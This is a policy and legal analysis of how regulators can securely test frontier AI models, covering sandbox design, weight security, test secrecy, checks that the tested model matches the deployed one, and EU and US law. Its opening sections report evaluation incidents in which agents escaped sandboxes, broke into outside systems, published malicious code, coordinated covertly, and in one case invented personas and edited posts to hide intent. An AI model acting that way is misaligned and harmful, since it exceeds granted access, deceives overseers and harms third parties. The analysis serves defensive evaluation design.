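To isolate its agents, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, closed-off environments without direct access to the internet. The agents fetched the software they needed from an internal store that could reach the internet, and OpenAI's technical report describes how they reached the internet through it. In May, agents began leaving messages for each other in the store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. The company took the store offline and resumed cyber evaluations two days later.

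From 8 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw in the store to get online, where they looked for help with their test tasks. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. The sandboxes had also failed to keep the agents apart. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel.

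Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models reached real companies' systems without needing to break out of their test environment. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the private evaluator that supplied the environment. The models treated the companies' systems as part of the exercise and got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

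Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July, although the earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider review later raised the number of incidents to four, all in environments from the same partner. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular said, fairly, that this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, but one supplier's mistake affected three developers. A regulator that tests every company's models in the same environment could repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

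AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters, because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

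GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one line of activity and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

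AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. So outgoing traffic is worth watching even where a cap on volume would achieve nothing. However, the alarm came from general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.

The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and thought this made attacks on real targets entirely predictable. AISI replies in part that it uses detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and that open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models. The lack of sandboxing is still hard to excuse, because AISI's agents began targeting real people on 25 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July and Anthropic had stopped all its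 cyber evaluations on 23 July.

### What the environment has to guarantee

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except through a shared internal store | Left on by mistake | On by choice |
| How the agents reached real systems | They exploited an unknown flaw | They used an open connection | They used the access they had |
| Time until discovery | 11 days | About three months for the earliest incident | 3 days |

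A better sandbox would have helped OpenAI but would have done nothing about AISI's decision to allow internet access. An environment for testing agents has to guarantee several things:

- The internet is off unless someone has justified turning it on for a particular test, and then the agent can reach only approved addresses.
- Every service the agent can use counts as part of the boundary. A software store should be a fixed, read-only copy made before the run, with no connection to the outside.
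- Runs can't communicate. Each has its own login and storage, and the host deletes both at the end.
- Before every test, someone tries to get out from inside the environment. Anthropic relied on an assurance that was wrong, and a simple connection test would have exposed the error.
- Monitoring works during the run and can stop it automatically. People on duty should have to stop a run when they can't explain an alarm.
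- The task is solvable, and the instructions say which systems the agent may attack. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its limits, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere.
- The tools the agent controls run on different machines from the weights. Otherwise an agent that takes over its sandbox might be able to copy the model.

The last point matters more if the regulator hosts the model. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. None of AISI's agents tried to break into AISI's internal systems, but a regulator can't assume that the model it tests won't try.

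These measures make tests less realistic. AISI's agents used the internet to download tools, and a human attacker would do the same. The regulator can copy common tools into the environment beforehand, but it will miss some, which may lower the model's score. This is acceptable for most tests. If a test needs the live internet, the regulator could have a person approve each new address, which would be slow but much safer.

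Regulators can't avoid the problem by testing only the product on sale, because they need the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do. The product does seem safer to test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports OpenAI's finding that its agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often in the standard ChatGPT set-up.

Some researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). That is plausible in the long run, since the next model may find flaws that no human tester knows about. But two of the three cases happened without a new flaw, so regulators can still gain a lot from ordinary care.

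### How secure a government host should be

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which sets out a scale of security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers a host should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the host should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
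| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

A regulator using a remote interface holds no weights, so SL3 would be a sensible minimum for its logins and ordinary tests. SL4 is the lowest sensible level for a copy of a frontier model, because a government is an obvious target for other governments. Information about the 100 unrepaired flaws needs the same protection, since a foreign intelligence service could use it immediately.

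The host should also be at least as secure as the developer. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer. If the government keeps an equally secure copy, the chance of theft from either place rises to about 4%. If the government's risk is 10%, the total is about 12%, and the developer can do little to reduce it.

Regulators probably don't meet this standard today. AISI is probably one of the most experienced government hosts, and its incident report provides mixed evidence. AISI separated its test machines from its other systems, detected the unusual traffic and reacted quickly. But it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, and its judgement about risk was out of date. The incident doesn't show whether AISI could protect a file of weights from a state's hackers. The Commission is still building its secure test environments, so it has even less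 of a record. A regulator that wants developers to trust it with a copy of the weights should first have independent specialists attack its systems, and publish the level of security it reached.

### The developers' objection

Developers argue that deeper access puts their most valuable secrets at risk. The objection is strong when a regulator asks for a copy of the weights, as the LLaMA leak shows. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box methods through an interface, without direct access to the parameters. They think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and would reduce the risk further with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, giving each person only the access their job requires, and dividing sensitive tasks between several people.

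The reply works well against theft of the weights but is less complete against other risks. An interface can leak details of the model gradually, as Carlini and colleagues showed, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model without stealing anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. The AI Office would need to be especially careful about this because it supervises all the large providers.

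Keeping the model with the developer doesn't solve the containment problem either. OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own environment, and the company took longer to notice than AISI did. A developer that offers to host dangerous tests should therefore have to show that its environment meets the same conditions as a regulator's.

A regulator can usually accept a developer's refusal to hand over a copy of the weights. If the developer also refuses to run the regulator's code where the weights are held, with a limit on what data can leave, it should have to explain which secret would still be at risk.

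## Keeping the tests secret and checking that the right model was tested

A regulator's finding can be wrong even when the weights are secure and no agent escapes. The developer may have seen the tests and prepared the model for them, or the endpoint may have run a different model from the one customers use.

### Why a regulator hides its tests

If the developer in the example obtained the regulator's 500 exploit-writing tasks, it could train its next model to refuse those tasks while the model still helped with similar ones. The regulator would then wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Training on the solutions instead would make the model look more capable than it is.

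Some tests also contain information the developer has no right to know, such as the 100 unrepaired flaws or the national-security information that AISI says state evaluators can bring into their tests.

Prompts can leak in several ways:

- **Logs.** Servers usually record requests so that engineers can trace faults, and backups then copy those records.
- **Caches.** To save time, a server may keep its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. The copy can outlast the test. On a shared server, a faster reply could also tell another customer that someone had recently sent the same text.
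- **Abuse monitors.** Filters look for people asking for working exploits, and may save the conversation for staff to review. The regulator's tasks are exactly what these filters look for.
- **Support staff.** When a run crashes, the regulator's engineer may paste the prompt into a message to the developer's liaison.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Anthropic says its outside evaluators use settings under which it retains no content. The Code's promise doesn't cover the Commission's own tests, so the Commission should set its own terms in its access decision and explicitly mention caches, monitors and support messages.

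A regulator can also look for leaks afterwards. It could pick 250 of its 500 tasks at random, test the current model on only those, and test the next model on all 500. If the next model solves 60% of the previously used tasks but 45% of the unused ones, the regulator should suspect a leak, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

### The logging conflict

Under Article 2(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission can have logging disabled, but only "to the extent necessary". The power covers "any logging measures that could track or record" the Commission's access. That includes more than logs of prompts, since a list of login times also tracks access.

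The developer has a good reason to want logs. If a thief stole the regulator's login and started copying activations while all logging was off, the developer could not tell the thief from the regulator or find out later what the thief took.

There are four ways to reconcile the two needs:

| Arrangement | What the developer can read | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only logs | Account, time, type of operation, volume and destination | Small thefts look normal, and the size of requests hints at the tests |
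| Logs encrypted to a third party | Metadata, and the content only if the third party unlocks it | The developer's server handles the text before encrypting it |
| Logs held by the regulator | Only what the regulator passes on | A dishonest evaluator could edit them |
| Secure enclave | The timing and volume of encrypted traffic | A flaw in the hardware or the approved code exposes the tests |

Metadata is enough to catch many serious problems. AISI's security team noticed its misbehaving agents because of where their traffic was going, and a 2 TB download is visible without reading any prompts. The regulator and the developer should still agree on the exact metadata fields, because a field recording the abuse filter's verdict, for example, would reveal to the developer which topics the regulator is testing.

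The server encrypts each log entry with a public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The parties can split the private key among the regulator, the developer and an outside body so that any two of them can open the log after an alarm. But the developer and the outside body could then open it without the regulator, so a safer rule would always require the regulator's part of the key.

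If the regulator holds the logs, it can send the developer a hash of each day's file. The hash would expose any later edit without revealing the file's content. An expert appointed by the Commission could also keep the logs.

Enclaves avoid most of the conflict, since the developer never handles readable prompts. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running whole audits this way.

For most tests, the best arrangement is for the developer to keep metadata and the regulator to keep the full log, with a daily hash. The 100 tasks with unrepaired flaws justify an enclave. The Commission could probably not show that it was "necessary" to disable the metadata as well, unless the metadata revealed the tests.

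### How the tested model could differ from the deployed one

Many differences between the model the regulator tests and the one customers use are accidental. The developer may quantise, or compress, the model for customers but give the regulator the uncompressed version. A busy service may route some requests to another version. An engineer may leave a filter on or load a later checkpoint.

Such mistakes can be large and hard to notice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, which found that some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from picking the most likely tokens. The model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the bug went undetected for weeks. A regulator testing during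 those weeks would have underestimated the model.

A developer could also do this deliberately, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had revealed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

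An AI developer would find it easier than Volkswagen did to recognise a test, because the regulator logs in with its own account. The developer could connect that account to a more cautious model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trick by companies that resell access to models. The reseller's software recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one.

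### Hashes, software lists and attestation

No single check rules out all of these differences, so the regulator should combine several. This order makes sense because the later checks rely on the hash and the software list.

| Check | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether the weight files have changed since the developer recorded them | Whether the endpoint uses those files |
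| Signed software list | What the developer says surrounds the model | Whether the list is true |
| Remote attestation | What the regulator's machine loaded | What customers' machines loaded |
| Statistical comparison | Whether two endpoints behave alike | Small or rare differences |
| Repeat runs | Whether the recorded model could have produced a given answer | Answers that nobody repeats |

Before the first test, the developer computes a hash of every weight file and gives the hashes to the regulator. At 2 GB a second, hashing the assumed trillion-parameter model takes about 17 minutes. Compressing the model changes the hashes, so the developer has to supply a set for each version it serves to customers.

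The signed list should name the software that runs the model, the numerical precision, the system prompt, the default sampling settings, the filters and the routing rules. The signature proves only who made the list, but it is still useful. If the Commission got the list through a formal request for information, it could fine the developer if the list was false.

Remote attestation can connect the hashes and the list to a running machine. For the signed attestation report to identify the model as well as the program, the software must hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the report.

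The loss of speed depends on how many requests the regulator sends at once. On one H100 accelerator, Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests but by 15% with a single request, which a researcher trying one prompt at a time might notice.

### Comparing the endpoint with the public service

The regulator can buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer who is asking, and compare the answers with those from the regulator's endpoint. This is the equivalent of driving Volkswagen's cars on the road. It works only for the version on sale, so it can't check a helpful-only model, which has no public version to compare it with.

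*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing models very cheaply by asking each to choose from a short list of items, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some items more often than others, and these preferences differ between models.

Suppose the public service picks "blue" 700 times out of 1,000, and the regulator's endpoint picks it 20 times out of 50. If both had the same preferences, the regulator would expect about 34 blues in its 50 answers. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

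χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here it comes to about 20, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the two endpoints were the same.

Miao and colleagues asked each of five such questions 50 times, for a total of 250 requests per check. They tried every pairing of 16 models, including closely related models from the same company. For the four models they studied most closely, the check was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the 5,000 reference answers for a model cost less than a dollar.

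The test compares behaviour, not weights, so it can also fail when the model is the same. One of the four models, GPT-6 Sol, failed every time after larger changes to its instructions, so the regulator has to use the same system prompt and settings on both endpoints. The 16 models didn't include compressed copies of one another, so the results provide little evidence about quantisation.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look instead for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For each answer they calculate

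*z* = (*S* − *E*) / √*V*

where *S* is how surprising the claimed model finds the whole answer, *E* is how surprising it would expect its own answer to be, and *V* is the expected variance. They first adjust for temperature, then count the answers with *z* above 3. This requires the weights, so the regulator would have to run the calculation wherever the developer keeps them.

With 200 requests, the test cost less than $0.16 in access charges and took two to eight minutes on one accelerator. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

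The test's failures matter more to a regulator. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The test detected it no more than 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. Services that used 4-bit weights almost always passed the test when answers were short. A regulator therefore can't rely on this test to detect a slightly different checkpoint or a compressed copy.

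Cai and colleagues had similar trouble with compressed models. Their text classifiers distinguished originals from 8-bit copies no better than chance. Benchmarks didn't help much either. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that methods based only on outputs often fail under realistic substitution.

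A difference too small to detect this way may not matter if the regulator wants an average score, but it could matter a great deal if the regulator is looking for a rare behaviour, such as one working exploit in 3,000 runs. Compression also harms some models more than others, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost about five percentage points on a mathematics test when compressed.

A dishonest developer could also recognise the identity questions and send only those to the model on sale. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of this risk with specially constructed queries. The regulator should write its own identity questions and mix them with its real tests. It shouldn't send secret tasks through the customer account, where the developer's usual logging applies.

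### Repeating runs

If the regulator has access to a trusted copy of the model, perhaps in an enclave, it can rerun a sample of its tests and compare the answers. The answers may not match exactly, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. The answers vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and that order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling.

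Their solution is to fix the randomness. The server gives each possible next token a score,

score = ℓ + *T* · *g*

and picks the highest. ℓ is the token's logit, *T* is the temperature, and *g* is a random number that depends only on a starting value called the seed. A checker with the same seed knows every *g*, so only differences in the logits can lead it to a different token. If the server returned "B" and the checker scores "C" at 7.31 and "B" at 7.30, rounding could explain the difference. If "B" scores 4, the server probably ran something else.

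On models of up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the same model and settings. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed up to about 5,000 to detect a subtler form of compression. When the two sides ran the largest model on different kinds of accelerator, the standard version failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

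The developer can provide stronger evidence by also sending compressed fingerprints of the activations, which reduced the number of tokens needed to detect a 4-bit copy to two. The fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text. A dishonest developer could write an answer with a different model, run the text through the right one, and send the resulting fingerprints.

The checker can repeat runs quickly by processing each finished answer all at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating it. The 3,000 long runs in the earlier example contain 600 million tokens. Checking 1% of those tokens would take four to seven minutes on equipment that generates 5,000 tokens a second. By comparison, the zero-knowledge proofs they cite would take about 18 days for one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

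These checks make accidental differences easy to find and deliberate ones risky for the developer, but they don't make deception impossible. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves its highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, and in January 2026 it judged that neither that level nor the one below it was feasible yet.

A match can also go out of date because developers keep changing their services. The regulator could repeat the 250-request comparison every day for less than $20 a year. At the 5% error rate that Miao and colleagues used, a service still running the right model would fail about 18 times a year, so the regulator should investigate only after several failures close together.

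### An acceptance test for a new environment

The regulator should check that everything in a new environment works before relying on it. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points but have no official status.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a known benchmark result | On 2,000 questions, the score is within 2 percentage points of the known one |
| Compare gradients with finite differences | The two agree within 1% at each of 20 layers |
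| Find a planted behaviour | The testers correctly sort ten copies, five of them altered |
| Measure throughput | The endpoint processes 5,000 tokens a second for 24 hours, with 50 runs at once and under 1% of them failing |
| Confirm what the developer can see | The developer's records contain none of 100 marker strings, and only the agreed metadata |

The regulator should first run a benchmark on a public model whose score is well established, using the same prompts and settings as the original test. If the score differs from the established one, the test environment is probably at fault. The regulator can then run the benchmark on the developer's model and compare the result with the developer's own.

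**Gradients.** A faulty backward pass still returns numbers that look plausible. To check them, the regulator shifts the activations at one layer a small distance in some direction, then the same distance the opposite way from the starting point, and compares the resulting log-probabilities of an answer. Suppose the log-probability of "C" is −3.9088 after a step of 0.01 and −3.9152 after the opposite step. The slope is 0.0064 / 0.02, or 0.32. If the slope from the backward pass is 0.318, it differs from the measured slope by about 0.6% and the layer passes.

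The regulator should check the gradient along its own direction and several others, such as a probe's, because a gradient with some entries missing could still pass along its own direction. The check also needs 4-byte numbers, since rounding in 2-byte arithmetic can hide the small changes it measures.

To test the environment's tools, one team fine-tunes five copies of the model to do something odd, such as calling any program safe if it contains a certain variable name. It gives five other copies harmless extra training. A second team, which doesn't know the planted behaviour, has to use the tools to find the copies that have it. Even if the second team knew there were five, it would have only a 1 in 252 chance of picking them all correctly by guessing. LoRA makes the test practical because the ten copies can share one set of frozen weights. Passing shows that the tools work together, though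 a behaviour that arose naturally may be harder to find.

The regulator should measure throughput on realistic runs, with tools in use and activations being saved, because an endpoint that is fast on short questions may still be too slow for the regulator's work.

To check whether the developer keeps records of the test prompts, the regulator sends 100 prompts that each contain a different random string, including some that should set off the abuse monitor. Someone then searches the developer's logs, caches, review queues, support messages and backups for the strings. Before the test, the regulator needs to send one string with logging on and confirm that the search finds it, because a broken search would also find nothing. Someone should repeat the search after a month, in case some records reach the backups late.

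A developer could still hide a copy from the search, so the regulator can keep the strings and test the developer's next model on them. If that model assigns them much higher probabilities than it assigns to new random strings, the developer has probably trained on the regulator's prompts. A negative result would be weaker evidence that the developer has not, because a model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data.

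## Legal limits on access and disclosure

Even when the environment works, a developer can object that the law forbids or limits using it. In the running example, the developer might say that its weights are trade secrets, that a forced inspection is an unlawful search, that American export rules stop it from showing the model to Europeans, or that its training data contains other people's personal information. Most of these objections affect how a regulator handles what it sees, and only a few could prevent the inspection. The export rules are the most serious because the US government can tighten them overnight with a letter.

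### Business secrets in the EU

Two secrecy rules apply to the European Commission as soon as it receives information. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, explicitly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The Implementing Regulation extends these duties to the Commission's outside experts.

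A developer has a good argument that access must be "strictly necessary" under Article 78 of the Act. The Implementing Regulation requires only that access be "appropriate", but the developer could say that a regulation made under the Act can't lower the Act's own standard. If the Commission could answer its question using an endpoint that returns activations, it would be hard to call a copy of the weights strictly necessary. The Commission could reply that Article 78 limits the data it collects, not the access it uses for testing. A probe that runs on the developer's machines and returns only scores collects very little data. The courts haven't settled this, so the Commission would be wise to explain in its access decision why shallower access is not enough.

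Articles 8 and 9 of the Implementing Regulation add more detailed rules, but mainly for proceedings that could end in a fine. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence:

1. The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out.
2. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can read the documents on the file without redactions. They can't show them to the provider, and the Commission can make them do the reading at its own offices.
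3. Within a week, these advisers can ask for a version that the provider may see. The Commission agrees only exceptionally, if the provider's defence depends on it.
4. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from the advisers, if disclosure would do more harm than the defence justifies.

A developer may worry about this kind of access even when it isn't under investigation, because its secrets could be in a file about a competitor. A company that volunteers documents also agrees to this access. The main weakness is that the Regulation doesn't forbid outside advisers from later joining a company in the same market. An adviser who does so within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents, but an adviser who has read how a rival trains its models will still know it.

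The Commission can set a deadline for a provider to identify its secrets and justify each claim. If the provider misses it, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the provider has one week to object. The Commission must then wait at least another week after notifying the provider of its decision before it discloses anything. That second week gives the provider time to go to court. The EU's Court of Justice required such an opportunity in the competition case *AKZO Chemie* (1986).

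The duty of secrecy is well settled. In *Adams* (1985), the Court ordered compensation for a whistleblower after the Commission had let his former employer identify him. But money would be a poor remedy for stolen weights, so legal protection would not remove the developer's concern about security.

The provider's access to the file could also expose the Commission's secrets. The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's confidential and internal documents, but the Commission generally can't rely on evidence that the provider had no chance to answer. If the finding depends on the 100 tasks with unrepaired flaws, the Commission may have to show them at least to the provider's outside experts. It would be better to base the finding on the 400 ordinary tasks, which the Commission can replace afterwards.

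### Trade secrets in the United States

Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a government employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. But the Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, so an agency that hires outside experts has to bind them by contract. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release a document.

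The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Weights and unpublished system prompts should easily pass this test, especially if the testing agreement promises confidentiality.

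Exemption 4 may not protect the agency's own results, because the agency produced them itself. In a 2010 case brought by Bloomberg, a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption to loan records that the Federal Reserve had generated. On that reasoning, a journalist might obtain CAISI's finding that a helpful-only model solved 180 of 500 exploit tasks, but not the model's weights or system prompt. The agency could still black out details that would reveal the developer's secrets, or rely on another exemption. However, the law does not clearly entitle a developer to have every unfavourable score kept secret.

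### Compensation for lost secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take private property for public use without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. The law let the EPA disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property, but whether the EPA's disclosure or use counted as a taking depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

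| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No explicit confidentiality | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as a trade secret | Disclosure or use for competitors could be a taking |
| From 1 October 1978 | Disclosure and use on terms stated in advance | No taking |

A developer would compare its weights with the data from the middle period, particularly if an agency had promised to keep them confidential. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could grant in return for property. If selling AI is similar, a law can't make developers surrender their secrets merely as a condition of selling it.

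But Monsanto objected to its data being disclosed to others and used for their benefit. If an agency examines a model and keeps its findings confidential, the developer keeps its secret and its lead over competitors. A law that promises confidentiality and forbids the agency to share what it learns is therefore fairly safe from a takings challenge. It is less clear whether forcing a developer to give the government a copy of the weights would be a taking, because the developer would keep its own copy but no longer control every copy. Even if a developer won such a case, it would normally get money, not an order stopping the inspection.

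If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights from a government server, the developer would find a takings claim even harder to win, because courts usually look for a loss that the government intended or directly caused. The developer might have to show negligence under other laws, which have their own exceptions. An agency that wants a copy could reduce the developer's risk by agreeing in advance to pay for a breach, although nobody has a good way to price a leaked frontier model.

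### Compelled inspection in the United States

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of business premises and records as well as homes. A regulator that buys an ordinary account and tests the public product isn't searching anything private, but it probably is if it forces a developer to open its internal systems.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are necessary, and the statute limits the time, place and scope of each inspection. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a junkyard for stolen car parts.

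The Court interpreted this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels were not closely regulated, so it struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The Court required that owners first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker.

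AI has far less history of close regulation than mining, so a developer could rely heavily on *Patel*. The Senate bill that would require developers to hand over weights looks vulnerable to challenge, because it would impose heavy daily fines but provides no procedure for objecting to a request. A court might uphold it by letting developers sue before the fines build up, but Congress would be unwise to depend on that.

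The fix is simple because a model test rarely needs to be a surprise. A law could require the agency to send a written demand and give the developer, say, ten days to challenge it before an administrative judge. *Patel* also allows police who fear tampering to guard the hotel register until the hearing. The equivalent for a model is an order to preserve the exact version, its weights and its logs. With that procedure, the law's defenders probably wouldn't need to show that AI development is a closely regulated industry. Voluntary testing by CAISI also avoids the problem, as long as the developer's consent is genuine and the agency does only what the developer agreed to.

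### Proportionality and review in the EU

The Implementing Regulation has no procedure for contesting an access decision, but under the EU treaties a provider can ask the General Court to annul it, normally within two months. The provider can argue that the Commission had no legal basis, gave poor reasons, or asked for more than it needed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, so the Court would ask whether the access suits its purpose, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the burden is reasonable.

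A demand to run 500 tasks through an endpoint should easily survive a legal challenge. The Commission takes a greater legal risk if it demands a full copy of the weights without first trying an enclave or a supervised room. The Court gives regulators some freedom in technical judgements but still checks whether their evidence supports the conclusion.

Challenging the decision in court doesn't suspend it. The provider has to request a suspension separately and show that it has a serious case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Exposure of the model's weights would be irreparable, because money can't undo it. The provider would find it much harder to stop a test of the public version.

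The Court can also change the method of access. In 2020, its president partly suspended the Commission's demand for Facebook's internal documents in a competition case. Sensitive personal documents had to go into a virtual data room, where Commission staff could look at them with Facebook's lawyers present. A judge could similarly let the Commission use the weights only inside an enclave. The developer can certainly go to court, but how the courts will treat access to models is untested.

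### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Moving the supervised room to California therefore doesn't avoid the export rules, because they can apply whether a European inspector reads source code in San Francisco or downloads it in Brussels.

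On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence. According to public reporting, the order followed a warning that researchers had found a way round the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

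The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and, as worded, AISI and the AI Office. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, which seems inconsistent with its security purpose.

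Lawyers disagree about whether the department had this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. It notes that one provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the ban applied to foreigners from everywhere. It also argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so the developer has not released the technology.

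The Commerce Department could reply that a customer can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. This is a good answer for ordinary use but a weaker one for a regulator's endpoint, because access to activations and gradients makes reconstruction easier.

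No court decided the question. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June but had dropped the case by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The government could therefore send a similar letter just as quickly.

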